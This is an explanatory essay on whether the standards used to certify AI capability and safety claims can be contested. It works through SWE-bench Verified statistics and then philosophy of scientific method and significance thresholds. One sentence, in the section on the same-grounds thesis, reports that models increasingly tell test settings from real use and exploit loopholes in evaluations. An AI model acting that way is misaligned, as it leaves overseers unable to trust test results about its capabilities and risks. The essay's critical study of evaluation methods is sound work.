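# Whether the standards used to certify AI claims can be contested and revised

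## What the standards are and what it means to contest one

People who build, buy or regulate AI systems rely on two kinds of claims about them. A capability claim is that a system can or cannot do some kind of task. A safety claim is that a system's risk is below some level, or that its safeguards are sufficient. Inspecting a system is not enough to establish either kind of claim, so developers, researchers and government institutes run tests and judge the results by a standard. A standard is a rule that specifies which tests to run, how to score them and how good a result must be before the claim counts as established.

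Most tests of language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding assistants, are benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a set way of marking the answers. *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a brief for policymakers from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), warns that people already base decisions about regulation, funding and deployment on questionable readings of benchmark results. The brief advises readers to find out what the claim is, what the developer tested, and whether the two match. Checking the match means judging the standard as well as the system, and the same kind of evidence may not be enough for both.

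### One claim and the rules behind it

Developers have often used scores on SWE-bench Verified to support claims that one model is better at coding than another. OpenAI released this set of 500 programming tasks in August 2024 with the creators of SWE-bench, an older and larger benchmark. Each task comes from a real issue report in one of twelve open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the project's code from before the repair, and has to write a fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how experts picked the 500 tasks from 1,699 candidates, with three reviewers for each, and discarded those with vague descriptions or unfair tests.

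The answer key is a set of automatic tests hidden from the model. Some fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. Others pass on the old code and should still pass after the fix, to check that the repair didn't break anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes, so a working repair that fails an overly narrow test scores the same as no repair.

A protocol also has to set how many attempts a model gets and what software it works with. Models tackle these tasks through a scaffold, the surrounding program that supplies tools and feeds results back. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, compared leaderboard entries that ran the same model in different scaffolds and found scores up to 29.8 percentage points apart. Teams choose model and scaffold together, so the comparison does not isolate the scaffold's effect, but a leaderboard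 score clearly reflects both. The research organisation Epoch AI runs the benchmark itself and publishes its protocol in unusual detail. Its *SWE-bench Verified* gives the prompt, the tools, the limits on how much text a model may read and write, and the precautions against cheating, such as deleting later project history where a model could find the human fix. In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded the scaffold, the environments and the limits and ran key models again, and this change in the standard raised scores significantly.

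The 500 tasks are a sample meant to represent a task distribution, the whole population of tasks that the claim is about. The sample is lopsided. *SWE-ABS* (2026) counts 231 tasks from the web framework Django, 75 from the mathematics library SymPy and only one from Flask. A publication from the US standards agency NIST, as ExecutiveGov summarises it, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across a broader population of similar questions. "Better at coding" is a claim about generalized accuracy.

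The remaining two rules are the threshold and the decision rule. A threshold sets how large a difference must be before it counts. Many comparisons have had no threshold. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) describes an industry practice of printing the highest score in bold without testing whether the lead could be due to chance. A decision rule connects the verdict to an action, such as buying the model, releasing it or adding safeguards. OpenAI tracked progress in autonomous software engineering as part of its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for handling dangerous capabilities.

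### Six points, tested

OpenAI reported in February 2026 that the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) gives the lower score for GPT-5. The higher score belongs to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, according to ITPro's *Anthropic announces Claude Opus 4.5, the new AI coding frontrunner*. The six-point difference is 30 tasks out of 500. Could chance explain it?

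Miller's formulas give a first answer. The standard error of a score is the typical distance between the score on a sample of tasks and the score on the whole population of tasks. For pass-or-fail tasks it equals √(s(1 − s)/n), where s is the score and n is the number of tasks. That comes to 1.94 points for the older model and 1.76 for the newer. If the two results are independent samples, the standard error of their difference is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, about 2.6 points. The six-point gap divided by that error gives a z-score of about 2.3.

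A z-score can be converted into a p-value, the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if there were no real effect. Here p is about 0.02, which is often misread as the probability that the models are equally good. The significance threshold, alpha, is the highest p-value that an analyst will count as significant. The newer model's advantage is significant at the conventional alpha of 0.05, but not at 0.005, the stricter level that some statisticians have proposed for new discoveries.

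Alpha is also the accepted rate of false alarms, where the test declares a difference that doesn't exist. The opposite error is a miss, where the test fails to detect a real difference. If the newer model truly is six points better and the standard error is 2.6 points, a test at 0.05 would miss the difference about 37% of the time, and a test at 0.005 about 70%. A 95% confidence interval presents the same uncertainty as a range, built by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples. Here it runs from 0.9 to 11.1 points.

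### The same scores under other rules

The calculation so far assumed two independent samples of 500 tasks, but the developers did not run their tests that way. OpenAI left out 23 tasks whose solutions did not pass reliably on its machines, and gave GPT-5 a short extra prompt about verifying its work. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* describes scores averaged over five trials, and Epoch AI notes that recent Anthropic releases used all 500 tasks. The gap would shrink to 4.8 points, and p would rise to 0.06, if GPT-5 had solved all 23 omitted tasks; the gap would be 9.4 points if it had solved none.

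Pairing the results by task favours the newer model, because tasks that are easy for one model are mostly easy for the other, so much of the luck in the choice of tasks cancels out. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) measured this across many pairs of models and offers the rule of thumb that the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of one model's score. Here that would be 1.9 points, small enough to make the lead significant at 0.005. The exact answer depends on how many tasks only one of the two models solved. A lead of 30 tasks is no longer significant at 0.005 once that number reaches about 115. In the audit by Liu and colleagues, the median was 61 for neighbouring entries in the top thirty of the public leaderboard, which are much closer in score than these two models. Even with pairing, that audit could not separate any of the 29 neighbouring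 pairs at 0.05.

Grouping by source, by contrast, increases the uncertainty. Tasks from one project resemble each other, so 231 Django tasks carry less information than 231 unrelated ones. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) estimates the share of variation in outcomes that lies between repositories (the projects' code collections) at 0.034 for the median system. Even this small share matters because the groups are large. The standard correction from survey sampling multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the group size and ρ is that share. With a size-weighted average of 129 tasks per repository, the variance grows more than fivefold and the standard error reaches about 6 points, as large as the gain itself. This overstates the problem when two models are compared on the same tasks, since a repository that is hard for one is usually hard for the other.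 Grouping can still matter after pairing. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) examined nine pairs of neighbouring models near the top of MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of questions in many subjects, and found that grouping the questions by subject raised the number of unresolved pairs from four to six.

| Rule for the comparison | Gap (points) | Standard error | z | p | Passes 0.05 | Passes 0.005 |
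|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent samples of 500 | 6.0 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 0.02 | yes | no |
| Same, GPT-5 credited with all 23 omitted tasks | 4.8 | 2.6 | 1.9 | 0.06 | no | no |
| Same, GPT-5 credited with none of them | 9.4 | 2.7 | 3.5 | 0.0004 | yes | yes |
| Paired, by Wang's rule of thumb | 6.0 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 0.001 | yes | yes |
| Independent, corrected for repositories | 6.0 | 6.1 | 1.0 | 0.3 | no | no |

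Whether to make the repository correction depends on the claim. It is unnecessary for a claim only about bugs in these twelve projects, but a claim about Python projects in general needs it because the sample contains only twelve of them.

OpenAI's later audit found 82 faulty tasks, and removing them could widen or narrow the gap between the two models. If neither model had solved any of the 82, the gap would widen to about seven points. If the newer model had solved 30 more of them than the older one, the gap would disappear.

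The rule for choosing which scores to compare is usually unwritten. A "best score" is the highest of many noisy scores, so on average it is too high. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated this excess on the public SWE-bench Verified leaderboard by repeatedly redrawing the tasks and re-ranking all 173 entries. The estimate for the leaders was 0.9 points. A six-point rise is much larger than that, but seven of the 13 rises in the leaderboard's top score during 2025 were smaller.

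### Four ways to object

Someone who rejects the verdict "better at coding" may be objecting to one of several things. The mildest complaint is that someone misapplied the rule. Miller makes this complaint about the technical report for Meta's Llama 3 models, which computed every standard error with the pass-or-fail formula, even on tests that give partial credit. The formula is sound, and the remedy is to use it only on pass-or-fail tests.

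A more serious complaint is that the rule does not work even when everyone follows it. A 95% interval should contain the true value 95% of the time, but when Qiu drew 40 SWE-bench tasks from a single repository, ordinary 95% intervals contained a system's full-benchmark score only 83% of the time. Tests can fail in this way too if they lack construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability people say it measures. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, found that an experienced engineer could finish around 90% of the tasks in under an hour, and concluded that the benchmark mainly measures small, well-defined repairs in familiar Python projects. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) describes a way to check how well such a score generalizes, which is to build a new suite of tasks from Django,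 the source of 46% of the benchmark, and see whether models that do well on SWE-bench Verified also do well on the new suite.

Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, damages construct validity because the model can then score well by recalling answers. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some tasks. The usual defence is a held-out set, which contains test items that the system's developers never see. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a July 2026 programme that uses one.

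Other objections concern the rule's aim or how it weighs different kinds of error, not how well it performs. Even if SWE-bench Verified measured small repairs perfectly, a firm that wants whole systems designed from scratch could still call it the wrong test for that purpose. Similarly, two analysts can agree on every figure in the table above and disagree about alpha, because one is more concerned about false alarms and the other about misses.

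The last complaint is about authority. OpenAI helped to choose the 500 tasks, scored its own models on them, and in February 2026 stopped reporting the scores and recommended that other developers do the same. A competitor could accept all of OpenAI's findings and still ask why OpenAI should be the one to retire the benchmark. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, by contrast, was open for public comment as a draft until 31 March 2026. A comment period gives outsiders a recognised way to object, though it does not make the practices right.

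One event can prompt several of these complaints. OpenAI's omission of 23 tasks is a misapplication of the rule if the rule requires all 500. It is evidence against the rule if the tasks cannot run reliably on ordinary machines. And if each developer decides for itself which tasks to leave out, the omission raises the question of who is entitled to decide.

### The same-grounds thesis

The same-grounds thesis is the view that standards may be revised for the same kinds of reason as the claims they are used to judge. The strong form covers every part of every standard and every kind of reason. Any kind of reason that could lead a careful person to give up the claim "this model is better at coding" could also lead them to give up the answer key, the choice of tasks or the significance threshold. The weak form is only the view that some parts of some standards may be revised for some of those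 reasons.

The strong form is false if there is even one part of a standard that such reasons cannot challenge. Alpha, the significance threshold, is the obvious candidate, since a p-value of 0.02 passes one threshold and fails the other but gives no reason to prefer either. The weak form is much harder to deny, because denying it means holding that no finding ever counts against a rule, even the finding that an answer key marks working code as wrong. Most of the disagreement is therefore about how far the thesis extends beyond its weak form and which parts of a standard it leaves out.

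The answer affects which models reach the public and with what restrictions. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) records that several companies released new models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. If the standard had instead required significant evidence of danger before safeguards were added, the same inconclusive tests would have allowed the models to be released without them. A stricter alpha makes danger harder to establish if the starting assumption is that a model is harmless, and makes safety harder to establish if the starting assumption is that it is dangerous.

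If the strong form is true, a developer whose model crosses a danger threshold may cite that result as a reason to change the threshold, and a regulator would have to weigh that reason like any other. If even the weak form were false, a test that everyone knew was broken would still be used to decide which models to release. A test can also stop working after it is adopted. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a protocol that catches a dangerous capability in one generation of models may miss it in the next.

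## Whether evidence can count against a rule of method

Larry Laudan, an American philosopher of science, argued that evidence can count against a rule of method just as it can against a scientific theory. He proposed the idea in *Science and Values* (1984) and stated it most clearly in the article "Progress or Rationality?" (1987). Benchmark protocols and sampling rules are rules of method, so if Laudan was right, much of the same-grounds thesis follows.

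Rules of method often look like plain commands, such as "avoid ad hoc hypotheses", where an ad hoc hypothesis is an assumption that someone adds only to save a theory from a failed prediction. Laudan thought that such commands leave out their purpose. Sankey (2020), in *Laudan, Intuition and Normative Naturalism*, gives the full form as "If one's goal is y, then one ought to do x". The argument then runs as follows:

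1. A rule of method is advice about means: to reach aim G, use method M.
2. The advice is good only if M leads to G more reliably than the alternatives do, and whether it does is a matter of fact.
3. People learn facts of this kind from experience, by comparing what happened when investigators used M with what happened when they used something else.
4. So experience can give people reason to keep, amend or drop a rule, as it can with any other factual claim.

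On this account the same advice can be good for one aim and bad for another. Avoiding ad hoc hypotheses is plausible advice for someone who wants risky theories, meaning ones that could easily turn out wrong. Laudan concluded that the history of science refutes it as advice for someone who wants theories that predict reliably. Copernicus shows how the advice can fail. His theory that the Earth orbits the Sun implied that the stars should appear to shift during the year. Nobody could see a shift, so he supposed that the stars were extremely far away. He was right, but astronomers took another three hundred years to confirm this by observation.

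Laudan had earlier judged theories of method by whether they fit educated people's intuitions about which episodes in past science were rational. He gave this up, partly because nobody can use a theory built on those intuitions to correct them. AI testing has a similar problem. If designers accept a benchmark because it ranks models in the order they expected, the ranking is poor evidence that their expectations were right. The 1987 article also separates whether a method was sound from whether the people who used it were rational. Developers who relied on SWE-bench Verified in 2024 may have chosen sensibly given what they knew, even though OpenAI later found 82 faulty tasks in it.

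Factual discoveries can change methods, and Laudan thought they could change aims too. In the older picture, which he called hierarchical, scientists settle disputes about facts by appealing to shared rules, and disputes about rules by appealing to shared aims, but they have no higher standard for settling disputes about aims. Laudan replaced this with a "reticulated", or net-like, model in which theories, methods and aims can each give reasons for changing the others. For example, after doctors learned that patients often improve after taking an inert pill, drug trials began to compare the drug with a dummy treatment. Limits on methods can also change an aim. If no available test could establish that a model will never cause harm, its developer has a reason to aim instead for evidence that the risk is below some level.

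### Conventions, decisions and revisable beliefs

Popper (1959) had given a different account in *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, where he treated rules of method as conventions, comparable to the rules of chess. He rejected the idea that philosophers could discover the right rules by studying scientists at work, because they would first have to decide who counts as a scientist, and that decision is itself a convention. Similarly, an institute that studies successful AI evaluations to learn what makes an evaluation good has to decide beforehand which ones were successful.

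Popper thought some conventions were better than others. He proposed a supreme rule for judging the rest, which was that no rule of procedure may protect a scientific statement from falsification. A critic could use that rule to reject a protocol that lets developers leave out any task their model fails, and would not need evidence about how the protocol had performed. Popper also judged rules by their consequences, asking whether they lead to contradictions and whether they help.

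Popper granted that the choice of rules depends on the choice of an aim. But once someone has chosen the aim, whether a rule serves it is a matter of fact, not convention. For example, a rule that developers must hide the answer key can fail to stop models from learning the answers. The rules of chess cannot fail in this way because they serve no aim outside chess. To that extent, Laudan's account fits the standards for AI better than Popper's comparison with games does.

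Rudolf Carnap's *Empiricism, semantics, and ontology* (1950) distinguishes internal questions, which people ask within a framework of concepts and can answer by logic or observation, from external questions about the framework itself. Carnap thought an external question, such as whether the world of things is real, was better understood as a practical decision about what language to use. He was writing about languages, but the distinction also applies to benchmarks. The hidden tests settle the internal question of whether a model solved a particular task, but whether passing those tests should count as solving the task is an external question.

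Carnap allowed facts about how well a language works to influence the decision to adopt it, but he thought they made the language advisable rather than true. Laudan could accept most of this. Finding that hidden tests reject working code is evidence against the factual claim that the tests identify successful repairs, and a practical reason to stop using them.

W. V. O. Quine, one of Carnap's leading critics, held that no statement is immune from revision. Nola and Sankey (2000), in *After Popper, Kuhn and Feyerabend*, take this to cover the sciences, principles of method and even logic. On their reading, if the whole system of beliefs fits badly with experience, people may revise any part of it. Quine later compared the theory of knowledge to engineering. Once people specify an end, such as successful prediction, what they ought to do depends on what works. This is close to Laudan's first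 two premises. But Quine's picture gives little help in deciding which belief to revise when, for example, a model fails a task and the fault could lie in the model, the scaffold or the answer key. Laudan's approach is more specific because it compares a rule's record with those of its rivals.

Laudan wrote that he saw no grounds for treating any particular rule as immune from revision in principle. He did not claim that every rule could change at once.

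### When people disagree about the aim

If all rules of method are advice about means, evidence cannot bear on a rule until someone specifies the aim. Laudan answered that evidence can bear on aims too. He thought it irrational to keep pursuing an aim one believes is unreachable, and evidence can show that an aim is unreachable.

Harvey Siegel objected that this answer brings in a value judgement that no evidence supports. Observation may show that an aim is unreachable, but not that people ought to give it up. Freedman (2006), in *Normative Naturalism and Epistemic Relativism*, replies on Laudan's behalf that a naturalist rejects only supernatural or purely a priori sources of knowledge, and can still accept values. Historians can find out which values guide science, and Laudan had pointed out that scientists regularly criticise aims as unreachable. Freedman accepts that this reply leads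 to a kind of relativism. If the values come from scientific practice, they may change when the practice changes, so nobody can treat the ban on unreachable aims as permanent.

Freedman's reply does not remove Siegel's difficulty. A historian can find that scientists give up unreachable aims without showing that they are right to do so. Even if Laudan may conclude that they are right, the test only rules out unreachable aims and gives no way to choose among the rest. Small repairs and the design of whole systems are both reachable aims, and no record of past evaluations could show that a firm wants the wrong one.

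According to *Are Methodological Rules Hypothetical Imperatives?* (Resnik, 1992), Gerald Doppelt held that some basic standards do not depend on a further aim, so not all rules of method are advice about means. Laudan could answer that these standards have an unstated aim, but this works only if someone can describe the aim without mentioning the rule. Evidence can count against "Use a held-out set if you want scores that predict performance on new tasks", because the predictions may fail. It cannot count against "Use a held-out set if you want a proper test" if a proper test simply means one with a held-out set. Resnik found both accounts unsatisfactory and suggested giving up the distinction between rules that depend on a further aim and rules that do not. That goes too far for AI standards, where asking what a rule is for often shows whether a dispute is about facts.

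### Whether some rules must stay fixed

John Worrall, reviewing Laudan's *Science and Values* in 1988, argued that its model collapses into relativism. If no principle for evaluating theories stays fixed, Worrall wrote, people can say only that science has progressed by the standards they happen to accept now. A community with other standards could deny the progress, and nobody could say which side was right. *Normative naturalism and the challenge of relativism* (Sankey 1996) reconstructs his exchange with Laudan.

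Laudan replied in 1989 that keeping a rule fixed does not justify it. Even if scientists had used the same rules since science began, a relativist could still ask why those rules are any good. The relativist wants a reason to think that some methods work better than others, and anyone who has such a reason can defend present methods even if they differ from those of three centuries ago. Worrall answered that each justification needs another, so people eventually have to assert some basic principles without argument.

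Sankey mostly sides with Laudan. To call a change of method progress, people need evidence that the new method serves their aim better than the old one. They can have that evidence even if no rule of method has lasted through the whole history of science.

Worrall's worry still has a practical counterpart in AI testing. If a benchmark's protocol changes between January and July, a rise in scores may come from the protocol rather than the models. Epoch AI reran key models after its upgrade, which lets readers separate the two effects because the models stayed the same while the rules changed. So Worrall had a point, since people have to hold something fixed each time they revise a standard, though it need not be the same thing every time.

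### Reading a track record

A historian needs a rule of method to judge from the record whether any other method has worked. Laudan proposed the inductive principle that if one kind of action has consistently promoted an aim in the past and its rivals have not, people should assume that it will be more likely to do so in future. He argued that nearly every school of thought about method could accept this principle, and that if it is unsound, so is every other general rule for learning from experience. Once a rule has passed a test based on this principle, people can use it to help test other rules.

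Nola and Sankey doubt that such a simple principle is enough. Real records are mixed, and an investigator needs statistical methods to decide how many cases to examine and what they show. Suppose one method succeeded in eight of ten cases and its rival in five of ten. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.35, so a difference this large could easily be due to chance. The investigator also needs a significance threshold, a rule for selecting cases and a definition of success. Nola and Sankey conclude that Laudan's programme cannot be entirely empirical, because parts of statistics and decision theory do not rest on historical records. They also observe that Laudan's collaborators mostly tested rules much as scientists test hypotheses, by deriving predictions and comparing them with historical episodes, rather than by counting cases.

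It is still possible to learn from a record. An engineer can check a thermometer against a second instrument without first proving that the second one is perfect. But a check that relies on the rule being examined would be worthless, and testing a benchmark with the models it is meant to test risks being that kind of check.

Godfrey Guillaumin also argued that Laudan's account does not deal well with rules that used to work and then stopped working. Under an inductive principle, people should keep trusting a method with a good record, but that record may come from conditions that no longer hold. In AI, conditions change fast.

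### The rule against reusing a test set

Machine learning researchers have both broken and checked one of their rules of method on a large scale. They normally train a model on one part of their data, the training set, and measure its performance on another, the test set. In *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, Hardt and Recht (2021) pass on the standard advice to keep the test set in a "vault" until the end of the analysis. If researchers instead try many models on it and keep the best, that model's test error will understate its true error. Public benchmarks break this rule by design, because thousands of people compare models on the same fixed set for years.

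Probability theory shows why this should be a problem. If researchers choose a model without looking at the test set, the probability that its score on n test items differs from its true accuracy by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²). For k models, all chosen in advance, the probability that at least one score is off by more than ε is at most k times that bound. With 10,000 test items and 95% confidence, the margin of error is 1.4 percentage points for one model, 2.3 points for a thousand and 3.0 points for a million. So the number of models alone does little to make the scores unreliable.

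The greater danger comes from feedback. If someone fills in a thousand answer sheets for 10,000 yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, the best sheet will score about 51.6%. If that person then sees all the scores, reverses every answer on each sheet that scored below 50%, and combines the sheets by majority vote on each question, the combined sheet will score about 60%. On new questions, the same procedure would still be right only half the time. The ten-point gain is overfitting, a fit to the accidents of one test set that does not carry over to new data. The formula does not protect against this because it assumes that the answers are independent of the test items. Hardt and Recht explain that models people build with knowledge of earlier test results lack that independence.

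In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues checked whether years of reuse had done this kind of damage to two popular image-recognition benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They built new test sets by following the original procedures as closely as they could, and existing models did worse on the new images. According to the summary in *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025), many scores differed widely between the old and new sets, but the ranking of the models held.

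The lower scores alone do not show overfitting, because reuse may have inflated scores on the old test set, but the new images may also be harder. The models' rankings help to separate these explanations. If reuse had inflated scores by a large amount, it should have inflated those of the later models most, because their designers could learn from years of published results. The later models would then have lost much of their lead on the new sets, but they mostly kept it. This is good evidence that reuse did not inflate scores unequally enough to reorder the models. It could still have inflated them all by about the same amount, though Recht and colleagues thought it more likely that the new images were slightly harder.

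Reusing a test set removes the guaranteed margin of error, and many people had inferred that it would also lead researchers to pick the wrong models. That inference was a factual prediction, and the evidence showed it was largely wrong for the two benchmarks that were rebuilt. Laudan's analysis helps explain what this means for the rule "do not reuse a test set", because the rule serves more than one aim. Anyone who wants the guarantee must still obey it, since the guarantee is a theorem that assumes independence, and rebuilding two benchmarks could not have refuted it. But there is much less reason to obey the rule when the aim is to find out which of two image classifiers is better.

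The fall in scores counts against another rule, the practice of reporting a test score as a model's general accuracy. Scores were noticeably different even on a careful copy of the original test, and keeping the original test set secret would not have prevented this if the new images were simply harder.

The alternative, a fresh test set for every comparison, would restore the guarantee, but it would cost more and make results from different years harder to compare. For someone who mainly wants rankings, the reused set may be the better choice even if it does some harm. However, *Position* also cites work by Salaudeen and colleagues that limits this conclusion, in which performance on an original test set and on a recreated one were uncorrelated or even inversely correlated.

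### What changes with language models

Moritz Hardt, the textbook's co-author, has since written a book about benchmarks, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2026). Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) quotes him calling benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". He believes they are fundamentally broken but fixable, and he has studied how they drove progress despite their faults.

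According to *Position*, part of Hardt's explanation is that fixed splits between training and test data gave the field its own version of an "iron rule", the philosopher Michael Strevens's term for the requirement that scientists settle disputes by empirical tests. Researchers with very different ideas could compete because they all accepted the same way of scoring results. *Position* takes from Hardt the limited view that the scores can reliably rank models trained on the same data, across a set of related tasks.

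This view depends on the condition "trained on the same data". Researchers who competed on ImageNet generally trained their models on the same images, so no model had an advantage from having seen more of the test. Developers of language models assemble their own training data, often from large parts of the internet, and rarely publish it, so contamination may be worse for some models than for others.

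Test answers in the training data can reverse a ranking. Suppose that model A can solve 70% of tasks it has never seen, and model B 66%. A's training data included the answers to 10% of the test, B's included the answers to 30%, and each model solves every task whose answer it has seen. A will then score 73% and B about 76%. The weaker model ranks higher, even though neither developer looked at any test scores before training ended.

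The old advice to keep test data in a vault was meant to stop researchers from choosing models by their test scores. With language models, the test questions also have to stay out of the training data. Evidence that reusing test sets did little harm to the ranking of image classifiers therefore gives little reassurance about language models. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce parts of SWE-bench Verified, which shows that test questions do leak into training data, though not that the leak changed the ranking.

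This is the kind of case that troubled Guillaumin. Someone who applied Laudan's inductive principle carelessly might reason that reused test sets will continue to rank models well because they have in the past. It is better to use the evidence to support a rule that includes the condition, namely that a reused test set is often good enough to rank models trained on the same data. Developers did not refute that rule when they stopped sharing training data, because they were now working outside the conditions under which anyone had shown it to work.

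### Benchmarks as theories of an ability

Laudan's argument assumes that people can recognise success when they see it. In *The Evaluation Trap*, Kalaitzidis (2026) argues that benchmarks can take away their means of recognising it. Anyone who designs a test of reasoning or learning has to decide what counts as evidence of that ability, and so adopts a theory of what the ability is. Others then treat a high score as proof of the ability, developers build systems to raise the score, and the field gradually comes to understand the ability as whatever the test can detect.

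Kalaitzidis separates this process from contamination and from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people try to optimize it. Goodhart's law assumes that the target stays the same while the measure drifts away from it, but in this process the target changes too.

If Kalaitzidis is right, a benchmark's record can look good for the wrong reason. Suppose a firm wants to know whether SWE-bench Verified has helped it choose good coding models. It finds that its chosen models did well on other collections of small, well-defined repairs. This check is empirical, but it uses the same idea of coding ability as the benchmark, so it could not show that the idea is too narrow.

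The proposed remedy is to derive the test from the claim. An evaluator states the capability claim, identifies the theory behind it, and works out what mechanism the ability requires. The evaluator then checks that a system without that mechanism could not pass the test, and that the test can pick out a system that has it. If either check fails, a high score does not establish the claim.

Kalaitzidis applies this to a 2026 proposal by Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik for systems capable of "autonomous learning", or learning from interaction with the real world without human-run training pipelines. They suggest comparing machines with people on the number of attempts needed to learn a new task, and with children on the hours of exposure needed to learn a language. Kalaitzidis objects that a system might match the human figures through statistical optimisation, without learning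 from feedback in the way the claim requires. One better test would cut off the system's feedback from its environment and measure whether it adapts less well.

The audit identifies a way the test could mislead, but it does not give an example of a system that passes without having the ability. The audit also depends on the claim being about a mechanism, as Kalaitzidis acknowledges. A buyer who wants bugs fixed may not care how the model fixes them, and testing outputs is the right approach for that buyer.

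The broader charge, that a field cannot see the limits of its own benchmarks, seems too strong. Recht and colleagues worked within the benchmarks' own idea of image recognition, so Kalaitzidis could discount their result. But Brand and Denain examined the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and concluded that the benchmark is narrow, without any new theory of how models work.

Kalaitzidis says the procedure should be rejected if the tests it produces fail to distinguish systems that have the mechanism from systems that only imitate its results, or if ordinary benchmarks predict behaviour in genuinely new conditions at least as well. Neither kind of test sets its own standard for success at predicting behaviour in new conditions, so a comparison on that basis could go against either one. Kalaitzidis has not run that comparison, and describes the procedure's results as candidate criteria, not validated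 benchmarks.

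## Significance thresholds and the costs of error

A rule of method is easiest to test when it serves one aim, but a significance threshold is meant to limit both false alarms and misses, and these aims conflict. Lowering alpha, the accepted rate of false alarms, from 0.05 to 0.005 reduces false alarms but increases misses unless the tests use larger samples. Researchers can learn from experience how many errors of each kind a threshold produces, but someone still has to judge which mixture is better.

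### Where 0.05 came from

Ronald Fisher, the British statistician who popularised significance tests in the 1920s, described one in twenty (0.05) as an arbitrary but convenient threshold for significance. It corresponds to a result about two standard errors from the value expected if there were no effect. Fisher used it mainly to decide which results to ignore. He thought researchers had demonstrated an effect only when they could design experiments that rarely failed to give a significant result, so he never meant one p-value below 0.05 to settle a question.

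Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, used the threshold for a different purpose. They doubted that a test based on probability could show whether a particular hypothesis is true, and looked instead for a rule of behaviour that would not be wrong too often in the long run. An investigator first sets the rate at which the rule may reject a true hypothesis, then looks for the rule that keeps to that rate and rejects false hypotheses most often. A test's power is the probability that it detects a real effect of a given size, which equals one minus the rate of misses.

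An institute that tests 100 harmless models for some danger at an alpha of 0.05 should expect about five false alarms. This error rate applies to the hundred models as a group and does not help the institute judge a particular alarm.

Neyman and Pearson knew that their mathematics could not determine alpha. They recalled Laplace's problem of how many judges should have to vote for a conviction. The answer depends on whether the punishment is death or a fine, how dangerous a released criminal would be, and what people currently think about punishment. Theory can show how to control and minimise the risks of the two kinds of error, but they wrote that the choice of balance between them "must be left to the investigator".

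### The dispute over 0.005

*Redefine statistical significance* (Benjamin, Berger and colleagues, 2017), a paper by 72 researchers, proposed lowering the default threshold for claims of new discoveries from 0.05 to 0.005 and labelling results between the two "suggestive". Its main argument starts from how seldom researchers test effects that are real. Prediction markets and replication studies suggested that psychologists may test only one real effect for every ten that do not exist.

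If φ is the share of tested hypotheses with no real effect and 1 − β is the power, then at a significance threshold of α, the share of significant findings that are false is about αφ / (αφ + (1 − β)(1 − φ)). The table applies this formula to 1,100 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, starting from tests with 80% power at a threshold of 0.05.

| Alpha and sample size | False findings | Real effects found | Real effects missed | Share of findings that are false |
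|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 50 | 80 | 20 | 38% |
| 0.005, same samples | 5 | 50 | 50 | 9% |
| 0.005, samples 70% larger | 5 | 80 | 20 | 6% |

At the same sample size, the stricter threshold removes 45 false findings and loses 30 real ones. Benjamin and colleagues preferred the last row, and argued that researchers would save more money by not following up false leads than they would spend on larger studies. For a 500-task benchmark, 70% more data would mean another 350 tasks.

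The result also depends heavily on the base rate. If half of the tested hypotheses were true, only 6% of significant findings would be false, even at a threshold of 0.05. A developer who compares each new model with a much weaker predecessor is probably closer to that situation than one who tries dozens of small changes to a prompt.

Benjamin and colleagues also cited replications in psychology, where 50% of original findings with p below 0.005 held up, against 24% of those between 0.005 and 0.05. In *Justify your alpha*, Lakens, Adolfi and colleagues (2018) tested nearly identical figures and got a p-value of 0.015, which counts as only suggestive evidence under the proposed rule. They added that results just under 0.05 may replicate badly because some researchers keep trying new analyses until p falls below that threshold. They also asked whether the one-in-ten estimate was supposed to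 cover hypotheses in all of science, in one discipline or from one researcher.

Lakens and colleagues wanted researchers to choose an alpha for each study instead of defaulting to 0.05, and to justify it before collecting data, ideally by comparing costs and benefits. In animal research, for example, a stricter alpha requires more animals, and the best level could be above or below 0.05. Benjamin and colleagues had already conceded that the right threshold depends on the base rate, the number of hypotheses, and how harmful false positives are relative to false negatives. They still wanted a common default because a consistent benchmark helps readers. The two groups now disagree mainly about whether a shared default is worth having if it fits few studies well.

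In *Abandon Statistical Significance*, McShane, Gal and colleagues (2017) rejected both the old threshold and the new one. They would treat the p-value as continuous and weigh it alongside other evidence, such as the quality of the study and earlier findings, as well as practical costs and benefits. One of their objections is that the order of studies can change how their results are classified. Suppose two independent studies of the same effect give p-values of 0.003 and 0.03. If the 0.003 study comes first, it counts as a discovery and the other as a successful replication, because 0.05 still applies to replications. If the order is reversed, the first study falls short and the replication counts as a failure, although the evidence is the same.

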